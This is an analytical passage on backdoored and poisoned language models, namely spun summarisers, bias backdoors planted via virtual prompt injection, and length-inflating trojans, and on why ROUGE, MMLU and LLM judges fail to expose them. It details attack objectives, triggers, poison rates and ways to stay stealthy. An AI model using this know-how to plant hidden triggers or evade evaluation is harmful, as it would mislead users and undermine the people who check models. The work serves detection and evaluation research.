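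*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern for backdoors hidden in training data that supposedly improves benchmark scores. With GPT-2 as the scorer, planted inputs had a lower median perplexity than clean ones on all three tasks. The researchers also ranked examples by the fine-tuned model's loss on the outputs, which is the logarithm of perplexity. They measured the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random planted example ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, so planted examples almost always ranked as less suspicious than clean ones. The paper acknowledges that filtering in the opposite direction might work.

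A defender would have to know which direction to use, which depends on the attacker. *Winter Soldier* (2025) makes no attempt to disguise its planted text. A standard quality classifier rated every planted example low quality, and the paper concludes that a developer could remove them with that classifier or a perplexity filter. Such text is more like the repeated "cf", which a filter can at least sometimes catch, than like the Mars sentences.

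How conspicuous a trigger is also depends on the detector. Jiang and colleagues tried IMBERT, a defence that deletes the words in each input that receive the most attention from the poisoned model. They gave it the exact number of tokens in the trigger, which no real defender would know. On billsum it found up to 39% of the tokens in the Mars trigger but at most 11% of those in the repeated "cf", the reverse of the perplexity filter's result.

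Unlike clean perplexity, the filter's score requires the training data, so a developer can use it but someone who downloads the finished model cannot. On billsum, a trigger's success as an attack revealed little about whether the filter would catch it. Repeated "cf" and Mars text of the same length worked about equally well against the summariser, but the filter caught at least 60% of the "cf" examples and at most 10% of the Mars examples. The filter could tell them apart because it scored the planted text itself, which no clean test set contains.

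## Summaries with a planted opinion: what word overlap does not register

A tester who scored triggered summaries with ROUGE would notice the tumour passage at once, because it shares so few words with a real summary. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the summary on topic and changing only the opinion it expresses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described such an attack, which they called model spinning, in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, two years before Jiang and colleagues' first paper. A spun summariser writes flattering summaries of articles that mention a chosen name, such as a company's, and ordinary summaries of other articles. Their longer paper, *Spinning Language Models* (2021), extended the attack to other opinions, datasets and tasks.

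An article has many acceptable summaries, so a spun summariser can favour a company and still produce one that a reader would accept. The attacker in these experiments controls the training process, as an outside firm hired to fine-tune a model would, whereas Jiang and colleagues' attacker could only add training examples.

### A second training objective

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a summariser's weights to bring its output closer to the reference summaries, and the remaining distance is the loss. To spin the model, the attacker adds a sentiment classifier that takes the summariser's output as its input, and makes a copy of each training article with the trigger inserted. The training then reduces four losses together:

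- L₁: the distance between the clean article's summary and the reference summary
- L₂: the distance between the sentiment of the triggered article's summary and "positive"
- L₃: the distance between the triggered article's summary and the reference summary
- L₄: the distance between the sentiment of the clean article's summary and "negative"

The total is

loss = αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂ + (1/c)(αL₃ + (1 − α)L₄)

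where α balances summarising against sentiment, and c, usually 4, reduces the weight of the last two terms. L₂ creates the spin. L₃ keeps the spun summary close to the article, and L₄ should stop the positive tone from leaking onto clean articles. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed L₃ and L₄, the classifier rated at least 99.5% of triggered summaries positive, but their ROUGE-1 was below 2 on the 0-to-100 scale. The model had in effect stopped summarising those articles.

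The classifier takes words as input, but during training the summariser produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Picking the most likely word would break the calculation that shows which weights to change, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov blended the words' numerical representations in proportion to their probabilities. If the summariser assigns 60% to "thriving" and 40% to "struggling", the classifier receives a 60/40 mixture of the two representations. Training can then move some probability from "struggling" to "thriving" wherever both words fit the article, without the attacker having to write any favourable summaries.

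### Scores with and without the trigger

In the first paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used BART, a text-to-text model with 140 million parameters, and XSum, a dataset of BBC articles that Jiang and colleagues also used later. They created triggered test articles by replacing a random token in each article with the trigger. They tested 15 triggers, some of them invented names. The table shows four, with sentiment scored from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

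| Trigger | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L, clean | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L, triggered | Sentiment, clean | Sentiment, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 41.63 / 18.82 / 33.83 | 41.01 / 18.27 / 33.19 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Twitter | 41.71 / 18.91 / 33.89 | 39.29 / 16.72 / 31.68 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Mark De Man (invented) | 41.76 / 18.82 / 33.90 | 39.71 / 16.83 / 32.05 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Crystal Palace | 41.71 / 18.82 / 33.88 | 40.77 / 17.95 / 32.97 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
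| David Attenborough | 41.79 / 18.95 / 33.96 | 40.95 / 18.05 / 33.21 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Clean ROUGE does not reveal the attack. All 15 poisoned models had a clean ROUGE-1 between 41.67 and 41.88, slightly above the unpoisoned model's 41.63.

Replacing a word at random damages the article slightly and lowered even the unpoisoned model's ROUGE-1 score by 0.62 points, so the right baseline for the triggered scores is the unpoisoned model on triggered articles. Against that baseline, the "David Attenborough" model lost only 0.06 points, while its sentiment score rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The "Twitter" model lost 1.72 points, and its sentiment score rose much more, to 0.69.

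ROUGE does separate the stronger triggers from the weaker ones. The eight triggers that raised sentiment above 0.6 all had a triggered ROUGE-1 below 40.2, and the seven with weaker effects all scored above 40.7. But the loss for "Twitter" is about as large as the change Grusky got from stemming. A tester who had somehow put the right name into the test articles and looked only at ROUGE would see a slightly weaker summariser, but could not tell whether its summaries leaned positive or negative.

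In the longer paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried other objectives with "Bolshevik" as the trigger. They replaced the sentiment classifier with a toxicity classifier to make summaries toxic. To make summaries read like success stories, they used a classifier that tests whether a text supports a given hypothesis, with "success" as the hypothesis.

| Objective | ROUGE-1: unpoisoned | ROUGE-1: poisoned, clean | ROUGE-1: poisoned, triggered | Summaries meeting the objective (same order) |
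|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.7 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.2%, 40.3%, 65.3% |
| Toxic | 41.7 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 31.3%, 31.3%, 48.9% |
| Success | 41.7 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 14.6%, 15.0%, 43.4% |

The percentages in the last column are rough. The toxicity classifier flagged 31.3% of an unpoisoned model's summaries of BBC news, which is implausibly many. The classifier that measured each attack's success had also steered the training, so a model could have learned that classifier's quirks as well as the opinion. Still, the example summaries show that the spin was real and sometimes crude.

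Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also converted the attack into ordinary data poisoning. They had a spun model summarise triggered training articles and discarded the summaries with low sentiment. For quality control, they also discarded those with a ROUGE-1 below 30, then added the remaining 79,960 to the training set, a poison rate of about 28%. A model trained on this mix had a ROUGE-1 of 41.5 on clean articles and 40.6 on triggered ones. It gave positive summaries for 53.7% of the triggered articles, compared with 41.2% for the original model.

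Translation scores fell more than summarisation scores. Spinning a German-to-English translator left its clean BLEU score at 39.4 but lowered its triggered score to 32.1. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the loss partly to the short texts, in which one altered word can change the whole meaning. A translator also has less freedom than a summariser in what it mentions.

### Clean outputs that changed anyway

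For most of these models, sentiment on clean inputs stayed close to normal. One exception was a summariser of American patents, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained on the BIGPATENT dataset with the same positive objective. The classifier rated 83.6% of the original model's summaries positive. For the poisoned model, it rated 91.7% of summaries positive on triggered patents and 44.3% on clean ones. ROUGE-1 on clean patents fell from 40.1 to 39.4.

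This shift of 39 percentage points in the tone of clean summaries lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.7 points. The shift probably comes from L₄, which pushes clean summaries towards the opposite sentiment to prevent leakage and can overshoot. The same thing happened on XSum when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave L₃ and L₄ full weight by setting c to 1. Clean ROUGE-1 was 41.1, close to normal, but only 21.7% of clean summaries were positive, about half the original share.

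Clean perplexity also failed to reflect changes in sentiment. For a GPT-2 model spun to continue news articles positively, clean perplexity rose only from 26.3 to 26.6, while the share of clean continuations that the classifier rated positive fell from 48.3% to 34.8%. These cases contradict the assumption that similar clean scores imply similar behaviour on clean inputs. The clean outputs moved away from the planted opinion, so these cases are not leakage in the usual sense, and a search for unexpectedly positive text would miss them too.

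For a summariser trained on articles from 38 news publishers, by contrast, ROUGE-1 on triggered inputs fell from 38.6 to 35.0, one of the largest drops in the paper, but the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 points. Across datasets, the size of a ROUGE drop is a poor indicator of how much opinion the attack added.

### How one word reverses a summary

One test article in the longer paper is about a lion that escaped from a South African national park. The unpoisoned model's summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 47.6. A model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained to produce insults wrote "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa", which scored 56.2.

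The insulting summary has 12 words, and nine of them match the 20-word reference (counting "Africa's" as two), so its ROUGE-1 is 18/32, or 0.56. The unpoisoned model's summary has 22 words and ten matches, which gives 20/42, or 0.48. Without "lazy", the insulting summary would have scored 18/31, or 0.58, so the insult lowered its score by less than two points, while its brevity raised the score by far more. Of the 12 spun summaries that the paper prints for two articles, nine had a higher ROUGE-1 than the unpoisoned model's summary of the same article and one tied with it. These are chosen examples, and on average spun summaries scored slightly lower.

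Some spun summaries changed the facts, unlike the harmless one about a lazy lion. In the first paper, one model's summary of a clean article said that Michelin had bought a tyre-fitting business for an undisclosed sum. With the trigger in the article, the same model contradicted this by giving a price of £1.5bn, and added that Michelin aimed to increase annual sales by 20%.

An invented example shows why ROUGE is so insensitive to changes like these. Suppose the 20-word reference is "An official inquiry has cleared the health minister of misleading parliament about the cost of a new hospital in Leeds". Four summarisers write "The inquiry has … the minister of lying to parliament about what the hospital would cost", each filling the gap with different words.

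| Wording in the gap | True? | Words shared with the reference | Words in the summary | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleared | Yes | 11 | 16 | 22/36 = 0.61 |
| not cleared | No | 11 | 17 | 22/37 = 0.59 |
| absolved | Yes | 10 | 16 | 20/36 = 0.56 |
| accused | No | 10 | 16 | 20/36 = 0.56 |

Changing "absolved" to "accused" reverses the meaning but does not change ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L, because neither word occurs in the reference. The false summary with "not cleared" even scores higher than the true one with "absolved". ROUGE treats a synonym and an antonym alike if the reference contains neither, so an attacker who reverses a verdict loses no more ROUGE than an honest summariser who paraphrases it.

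### ROUGE and human judgements of consistency

Results on real summaries are more mixed. In *SummEval* (2020), three experts rated the output of 16 summarisers on 100 news articles, partly for consistency, meaning whether the article supports everything in the summary. *SummEval* compared the experts' ranking of the systems with each metric's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and about 0 if they are unrelated. For consistency, tau was 0.53 with ROUGE-1, 0.59 with ROUGE-2 and 0.15 with ROUGE-L. At 0.53, two rankings agree on roughly three pairs in four, so ROUGE-1 was a moderate guide to which systems wrote summaries supported by the articles.

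The study's explanation for this correlation is that most of the systems, which date from 2017 to 2019, copied heavily from the articles. A copied sentence rarely contradicts its source. The average length of the copied fragments in a system's summaries, a measure that ignores the references, correlated with consistency at a tau of 0.65, higher than ROUGE-1's. If copying explains the correlation, it gives little reassurance about spun summaries, which add words that are not in the article.

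Individual systems with the same ROUGE score could also differ widely in consistency. In *SummEval*, a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article and a system called Improve-abs, which rewrote the text, both had a ROUGE-1 of 39.9. The experts gave the baseline an average of 4.98 out of 5 for consistency and Improve-abs 3.27.

ROUGE is less reliable for judging a single summary than for comparing whole systems. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) found that ROUGE-1 had a correlation with human judgement of 0.78 for whole systems but only 0.40 for individual summaries. In *References Matter* (2025), the correlations for individual summaries were weak or absent, and generally lower for recent language models than for the older systems in *SummEval*. In the same study, even summaries written by people averaged only 28.5 in ROUGE-L when scored against other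 people's summaries of the same *SummEval* articles. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of many metrics, likewise found that studies often report no correlation with human judgement or inconsistent ones.

Some of this weakness may come from the data. *CHI* (2026), which proposes a new measure of factual errors in summaries, reports that 81.6% of the individual summaries in *SummEval* received the top mark for consistency. With so few inconsistent summaries, it would be hard to show that any metric can detect them.

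ROUGE is least informative when two systems have similar scores, as a poisoned model and its matched clean model do. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems whose scores differed by the small amounts common in practice. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement for such pairs was near zero. ROUGE is still the usual choice, and *References Matter* found it in 79% of the recent summarisation papers it surveyed.

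Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge in the longer paper that ROUGE does not measure truthfulness or coherence. In the first paper, they defend it for a narrower purpose, using relative changes in ROUGE "as a proxy metric for the ability of model spinning attacks to preserve context". This use is fair. ROUGE did detect the problem in the runs without L₃ and L₄, where the triggered summaries lost all connection with the articles, and a small drop is reasonable evidence that a spun summary is still about the right subject. They argue that propaganda has to be plausible but need not be true, so ROUGE covers what their attacker needs, but it is not enough for a buyer who wants accurate summaries.

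One proposed detection test does not use ROUGE. The defender inserts each name from a list of candidates into a set of test articles, converts the model's outputs into vectors that represent their meaning, and measures how far each name moves them. A name that moves the outputs much further than the others is a likely trigger. With 40 company names as candidates, the test identified "Twitter" in all three models tested. "Facebook" also stood out, probably because the model treats the two names as similar. The defender does not need to know which opinion the attacker planted, but the trigger has to be on the list.

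Further training on clean data also weakened the spin. After 50,000 more steps, sentiment on triggered articles fell to 0.45, close to the unpoisoned model's 0.41. ROUGE stayed the same, so a defender who tracked only ROUGE could not have told whether the repair had worked.

### Sentiment scored by a language model

BART is small by current standards, and newer studies of planted opinions tend to use chatbots, whose open-ended answers have no reference text to compare them with. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 50 times as many parameters as BART. They tried to make its answers favorable or unfavorable to three subjects: abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. The trigger was a particular word, such as "lorry" or "btw", in some attacks and the subject itself in others. The attacker was the model's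 builder, so the poison rate could be anything from 5% to 100%.

They used two separate measures instead of ROUGE. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each triggered answer from 0 to 10, and they divided the rating by 10. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The next table gives some of the results for negative bias.

| Attack | Subject | Poison rate | Negativity | MMLU |
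|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 0% | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Joe Biden | 5% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Virtual prompt injection | OpenAI | 5% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | OpenAI | 100% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Composite word trigger | OpenAI | 100% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Preference training | Joe Biden | 5% | 0.61 | 0.21 |

Virtual prompt injection was the most consistent of these attacks. The attacker asks GPT-4 questions about the subject, adding an instruction to answer negatively, and then plants the questions and answers in the training data without that instruction. The victim's model learns to answer as though the instruction were always there. In the rows shown, each planted answer also began with a normal response, to entangle it with the negative content. Negativity rose to four times its original level, while the MMLU score was unchanged to two decimal places.

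MMLU did reveal one attack in the table. Preference training, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers, made the model very negative about Biden but also lowered its MMLU score to 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. A buyer who checked the benchmark would not want that model. Most of the other poisoned models scored within 0.05 of the original.

Positive bias barely worked. The lowest negativity score in any positive attack was 0.10, against 0.13 for the original model. Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already favourable to all three subjects and that positive answers were harder for it to learn. The planted positive answers about Biden had a perplexity of 7.24 under the unpoisoned model, compared with 5.39 for the negative ones.

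The scale may also be partly responsible. The judge's instructions define 0 as "no negativity" and 10 as extreme hostility, so a neutral answer and a glowing one could both score 0. A scale from hostile to flattering would have been better able to measure positive spin, as the classifier did for BART.

The two defences tested, CROW and CleanGen, gave very different results. CROW retrains the suspect model to make its internal activations more consistent, and it sometimes made the model worse. For the virtual-prompt attack on Biden at a 100% poison rate, negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after CROW, and MMLU fell from 0.46 to 0.28. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens with those of a second, trusted model as the suspect model writes its answer. It cut negativity on the same attack to 0.12 and left MMLU at 0.46, but the defender needs a trusted model and has to run both together.

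The study measures bias on triggered inputs and MMLU score, each before and after a defence. None of these four measures detects leakage, meaning bias on inputs without the trigger. A model that had become hostile to every politician would get the same scores as one hostile only to Biden, provided its MMLU score did not fall.

### Where judges err

Unlike ROUGE, a language-model judge needs no reference text, and a capable one should distinguish "absolved" from "accused". But it measures only what its prompt specifies. In their printed prompt, Das and colleagues ask the judge about negativity in general and give it the answer without the question, so an answer that criticised Biden's opponents could score as high as one that criticised Biden. They also don't ask whether the answer is true. A defender who asked a judge only about negativity would miss a toxic joke told in a cheerful tone,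 or a false sales figure.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the scores. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied judges of code summaries and commit messages, warns that this kind of result can be an artefact. Researchers often pool several people's ratings into one label and compare the judge with that label. If the raters disagreed, pooling hides the disagreement and can make a judge appear to match or surpass them. Raters are likely to disagree about political slant, so the warning seems relevant to planted opinions.

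Judges also disagree with one another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), different judges agreed 76% of the time, while a single judge agreed with itself 86% of the time when it repeated the same comparison. The results of a single-judge study, like Das and colleagues', therefore depend somewhat on which model is the judge. Adding judges helps less than it might, because large models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, according to research reviewed in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that a judge can agree well with people about which answers are better and still score all of them too high or too low. If that error is constant, it cancels out when the same judge scores the poisoned model and its matched clean model.

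Errors that depend on the style of the text do not cancel. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges favour their own writing, and that later work traced this to how familiar the text is to them. The virtual-prompt attack trained its models on text from GPT-4, and the judge, GPT-5-nano, came from the same company. If the judge was lenient towards familiar prose, the attack was stronger than its scores suggest. Das and colleagues mention self-preference and a bias towards long answers as possible problems, and recommend checking the scores against human ratings. The human raters would also need to be chosen carefully. In *SummEval*, crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with experts', and the examples it prints include factual errors that the crowd workers did not mark down.

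For rare leaks, the main difficulty is false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations treat a judge's verdicts as the truth, and proposes building its error rates into the estimate. If a judge flags a fraction t of slanted summaries and wrongly flags a fraction f of fair ones, and a fraction p of the summaries really are slanted, the fraction it flags in total is

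tp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of slanted summaries and wrongly flags 5% of fair ones, and that 1% of a poisoned model's summaries of clean inputs carry the planted opinion. The judge would flag 5.85% of those summaries, compared with 5% from a matched clean model that had no slant. A researcher would need more than 5,000 summaries from each model before that difference exceeded two standard errors, and a defender without the clean model could not tell how much of the 5.85% was false alarms.

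## Summaries made several times longer: a 2026 test with matched clean models

An attacker can also change only a summary's length, leaving its subject and opinions alone. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a summariser write a long summary when the user asked for a brief one. The motive is commercial. Some providers charge five times as much for each token a model writes as for each token it reads, so the longer summaries raise users' costs and may lead them to switch to a competitor. Length is also convenient for testing clean scores, since anyone can count tokens without knowing the planted phrases or trusting a judge.

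### A request for brevity that produces a long summary

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open models Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma3-1B and Gemma3-12B. The largest has 12 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as T5-small. Every document in their two datasets has a short and a long reference summary.

- Multi-LexSum covers civil-rights lawsuits. The court documents are too long for the models to read, so the input is an expert's summary of several paragraphs. The short reference is one sentence, averaging 30 tokens, and the long one is a paragraph, averaging 157.
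- CNN/DailyMail contains news articles. The short reference is the article's published highlights, averaging 65 tokens. Li and colleagues had another language model expand these into long references averaging 200 tokens.

Each document supplies two training examples. One pairs the instruction "Tersely summarize the above text" with the short reference, and the other pairs a request for a verbose summary with the long reference. To poison the data, the attacker takes 2% of the terse examples (1% of all examples), puts "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" in front of the instruction, and replaces the short reference with the long one. Multi-LexSum has 1,129 training cases with all three summaries, so the attack needs about 23 planted examples there.

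Li and colleagues also trained a matched clean model for every experiment. They tested each model on 200 held-out documents and repeated the length measurements with ten random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

They measured attack success by the inflation rate, which compares a model with itself:

inflation rate = 100% × mean length of triggered summaries ÷ mean length of the same model's terse summaries

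Adding the trigger phrase changed the length of the clean models' summaries by less than 7%, but it made the poisoned models' summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times longer on Multi-LexSum and 1.6 to 2.3 times longer on CNN/DailyMail. The difference between the datasets roughly follows their reference summaries, as the long references are about five times the length of the short ones in Multi-LexSum and three times in CNN/DailyMail. The user's bill grows more slowly than the summary because the user also pays for the input. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, lengthening a lawsuit summary from 30 tokens to 200 raises the cost of a request with a 1,108-token input by about two-thirds.

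The attack probably needs so few examples because the model doesn't have to learn a new skill. It already learns to write good long summaries from half of the clean training data, so the planted examples only have to connect the trigger to that ability.

### Similar ROUGE, different lengths

The inflation rate cannot show whether poisoning changed a model's ordinary terse summaries, because those summaries are its baseline. Li and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the stealth ratio:

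stealth ratio = 100% × mean length of the poisoned model's terse summaries ÷ mean length of the clean model's terse summaries

Neither case includes a trigger. If the ratio is near 100%, a defender counting tokens on clean requests would see nothing unusual. The table lists this ratio with clean ROUGE-L for the two triggers that precede the instruction.

| Dataset | Model | ROUGE-L, clean model | ROUGE-L, poisoned with "seriously" | ROUGE-L, poisoned with "Tell me seriously" | Stealth ratios (same order) |
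|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-LexSum | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.257 | 0.248 | 0.253 | 108.9%, 108.2% |
| Multi-LexSum | Qwen3-8B | 0.268 | 0.261 | 0.266 | 102.6%, 105.5% |
| Multi-LexSum | Gemma3-1B | 0.274 | 0.269 | 0.271 | 106.2%, 103.2% |
| Multi-LexSum | Gemma3-12B | 0.261 | 0.271 | 0.273 | 97.6%, 102.1% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 | 0.323 | 0.329 | 107.8%, 104.8% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Qwen3-8B | 0.352 | 0.354 | 0.357 | 111.8%, 102.5% |
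| CNN/DailyMail | Gemma3-1B | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 97.9%, 95.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Gemma3-12B | 0.526 | 0.326 | 0.311 | 109.3%, 102.8% |

Apart from the last row, poisoning changed clean ROUGE-L by at most 2.2 points on the 0-to-100 scale, and the largest changes were improvements. The length gap was widest for Qwen3-8B on CNN/DailyMail with "seriously" as the trigger. On clean inputs, the poisoned model's summaries were about 12% longer than the clean model's, but its ROUGE-L was nearly the same (0.354 against 0.352).

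A summary can grow without lowering its ROUGE score because of how F1 is calculated. If a summary of g words shares m words with a reference of r words, F1 is 2m ÷ (g + r). Adding k words, of which a fraction h match the reference, changes it to 2(m + hk) ÷ (g + r + k). The two values are equal when h is half the original F1. At an F1 of 0.352, the score stays the same if about 18% of the extra words match, which text on the same subject can easily achieve.

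Research on ordinary summarisers shows the same insensitivity to length. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, varied the length of CNN/DailyMail summaries and found that ROUGE F1 rose steeply at first and fell only gradually beyond about 100 words. Sentences picked at random from the article scored 24.5 in ROUGE-1 at 43 words and 29.6 at 85. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, compared two summarisers whose summaries averaged 78 and 56 words but had almost the same ROUGE-1 scores, 45.5 and 45.2. Both papers recommend taking length into account separately, and Sun and colleagues suggest dividing a system's ROUGE by that of random sentences of the same total length.

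Different behaviors can produce the same average length. On Multi-LexSum, Qwen3-0.6B's terse summaries were 8% longer than the control's after poisoning with "Tell me seriously". Every summary might have grown slightly, which would be a small change of style. Or 1.3% of clean requests, two to three of the 200 test documents, might have set off the full-length output while the rest stayed normal, which would be a leak. For a leak to explain the 12% gap on CNN/DailyMail, where triggered summaries are less than twice the normal length, about one clean summary in seven would have to be fully inflated. A histogram of lengths would distinguish the two explanations, but Li and colleagues report only means.

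### Synonyms of the trigger

In another version of the attack, the trigger is a request for brevity. The planted examples pair the instruction "Briefly summarize the above text" with long reference summaries, while the clean examples use "Tersely" instead of "Briefly". The poisoned Qwen3-0.6B wrote 6.8 times as much for "Briefly" as for "Tersely", and the poisoned Qwen3-8B wrote 7.1 times as much. The effect spread to words the attacker never planted, such as "succinctly" and "compactly". The clean models also wrote more for these words than for "Tersely", the only word for brevity in their training data, but the poisoned models wrote much more.

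This attack favors a common trigger, whereas attackers usually prefer a rare one. An attacker who wants to raise other people's bills has no accomplice to type a secret phrase, so the attack relies on honest users setting it off by accident.

The synonyms also complicate the claim of stealth. If "Briefly" alone counts as the trigger, an inflated answer to a request that begins "Succinctly" is leakage. The stealth ratios for these models, 108.7% and 107.0%, still look reassuring because every clean request in that test begins with "Tersely". A test set with more varied instructions would have revealed the problem without any special detector.

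### Variation between seeds

Li and colleagues describe the stealth ratios as modestly inflated in some cases and modestly deflated in others. Of the 16 ratios in the table, 13 are above 100%, and the average is 104%. This is weak evidence that poisoned models generally write more, because each pair of poisoned models shares one clean control. If we average the two ratios for each control, six of the eight averages exceed 100%, and six or more would do so about 14% of the time by chance.

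For a single ratio, the answer depends on how much a model's average length varies between seeds. Li and colleagues averaged each stealth ratio over ten seeds but do not give the spread. They do give it for the inflation rate, which for Qwen3-8B on CNN/DailyMail with "seriously" was 164%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, or 7% of its value. Suppose the terse summaries' average length also varied by 7% between seeds in both the clean and the poisoned models. With ten seeds each, the standard error of the difference would be

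7% × √(2 ÷ 10) = 3.1%

The 11.8% gap would then be almost four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The 2.5% gap for "Tell me seriously" would be less than one standard error. But the inflation rate is a ratio of two lengths from the same model, so its spread is only a rough substitute for the missing figure.

Other experiments show why the spread between seeds matters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of training data or method they had measured. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports similar variation on standard language-understanding tests. Across five seeds, scores on the most variable task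 had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (variance 18.22).

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of seeds each model needs if a researcher is to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Their own σ was 4.4 points, so they would have needed about 11 seeds per model to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2.

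With ten seeds per model, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 1.45σ. Qwen3-0.6B's clean ROUGE-L on Multi-LexSum fell by 0.009 with the "seriously" trigger, which ten seeds could reliably detect if σ were below about 0.006. Detecting Qwen3-8B's difference of 0.002 on CNN/DailyMail would require σ below 0.0014. In Jiang and colleagues' prefix-tuning runs on billsum, σ for ROUGE-1 was at least 0.003. If ROUGE-L varies as much here, ten seeds are too few to reliably detect the smaller difference.

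### A clean control that does not fit

In the last row of the table, the clean Gemma3-12B scored 0.526 on CNN/DailyMail, while its poisoned versions scored 0.326 and 0.311. Poisoning 1% of the training examples appears to have lowered ROUGE-L by at least 20 points, whereas the largest drop in any other row is 0.9 points. The paper does not explain this drop.

Li and colleagues' other measurements suggest an error in the row rather than a real effect. All five quality scores for the clean model's terse summaries are unusually high and close to the scores for its verbose summaries, which had a ROUGE-L of 0.541. But the stealth ratios of 109% and 103% imply that the clean model's terse summaries were about as short as the poisoned models'. Scores for long summaries may have ended up in the row for short ones.

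A second table has a similar problem. It lists results for the "Briefly" trigger on Multi-LexSum, but its Gemma rows closely resemble the same models' CNN/DailyMail results. For example, it lists an inflation rate of 197% for Gemma3-12B, while other attacks on that model produce rates of 640% to 700% on Multi-LexSum. The Qwen3 results are safer to rely on for the synonym attack.

A matched clean model is less useful if its scores are inaccurate. Without the other measurements, a reader could have concluded that clean ROUGE easily exposes this backdoor in the largest model.

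### When a small ROUGE difference means something

Besides seeds, the choice of test documents adds uncertainty, which a paired bootstrap can estimate. The researcher scores both models on the same documents and records the difference for each one. A program then randomly samples those differences with replacement, drawing as many as there are documents, and averages them. After 1,000 draws of this kind, the middle 95% of the averages gives a confidence interval for the true difference.

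Pairing helps because some documents are harder to summarise than others, and the difficulty mostly cancels when both models summarise the same ones. *BioMamba* (2024), a study of language models for medical text, compared two models on 500 test samples. Their separate confidence intervals for ROUGE-1 overlapped, but the paired bootstrap put the difference at 0.41 points on one task (interval 0.22 to 0.60) and 0.52 on another (0.14 to 0.88), and both intervals exclude zero.

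The width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test documents. If Li and colleagues' data were about as variable, their 200 documents would give intervals of roughly ±0.3 to ±0.6 points. Qwen3-0.6B's 0.9-point drop on Multi-LexSum would then be a real difference between the two models tested, while Qwen3-8B's 0.2-point gain on CNN/DailyMail could be noise. However, the bootstrap doesn't measure variation between training seeds, so a real difference between two particular models may still vanish when someone trains them again.

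Finding no significant difference is also not enough to show stealth, because a small test can miss a real one. A researcher would have to decide in advance how large a drop in score matters, then show that the whole confidence interval for the drop falls below that size. In Grusky's review of papers that report ROUGE, only 6% used even significance testing or bootstrapping.

The scoring software also adds errors. Li and colleagues help others check their scores by stating that they used Google's rouge_score package with stemming enabled, and which variant of ROUGE-L they computed. But Grusky found that the package's version of this variant, with stemming enabled, disagreed with the original ROUGE program on 19% of individual summaries. For the package's default variant of ROUGE-L, the figure was 98%. Like differences in settings, these errors matter less when one script scores both models.

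They matter much more to someone comparing a downloaded model with published results. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating descriptions of cited papers, found that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about three points, mainly because one stemmed words by default. Grusky took the baseline that copies an article's first three sentences and raised its ROUGE-1 from 40.34 to 73.89 just by choosing a faulty package and favourable settings. An attacker who publishes scores with a model could hide a much smaller loss in the same way.

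Even a precisely measured difference in ROUGE may not reflect a difference that people notice. Deutsch and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgement for summarisers less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart. That result rests on few pairs of summarisers, about 24 in one of their two datasets, and on uncertain human ratings. ROUGE-1 ranked systems correctly when they were 5 to 10 points apart.

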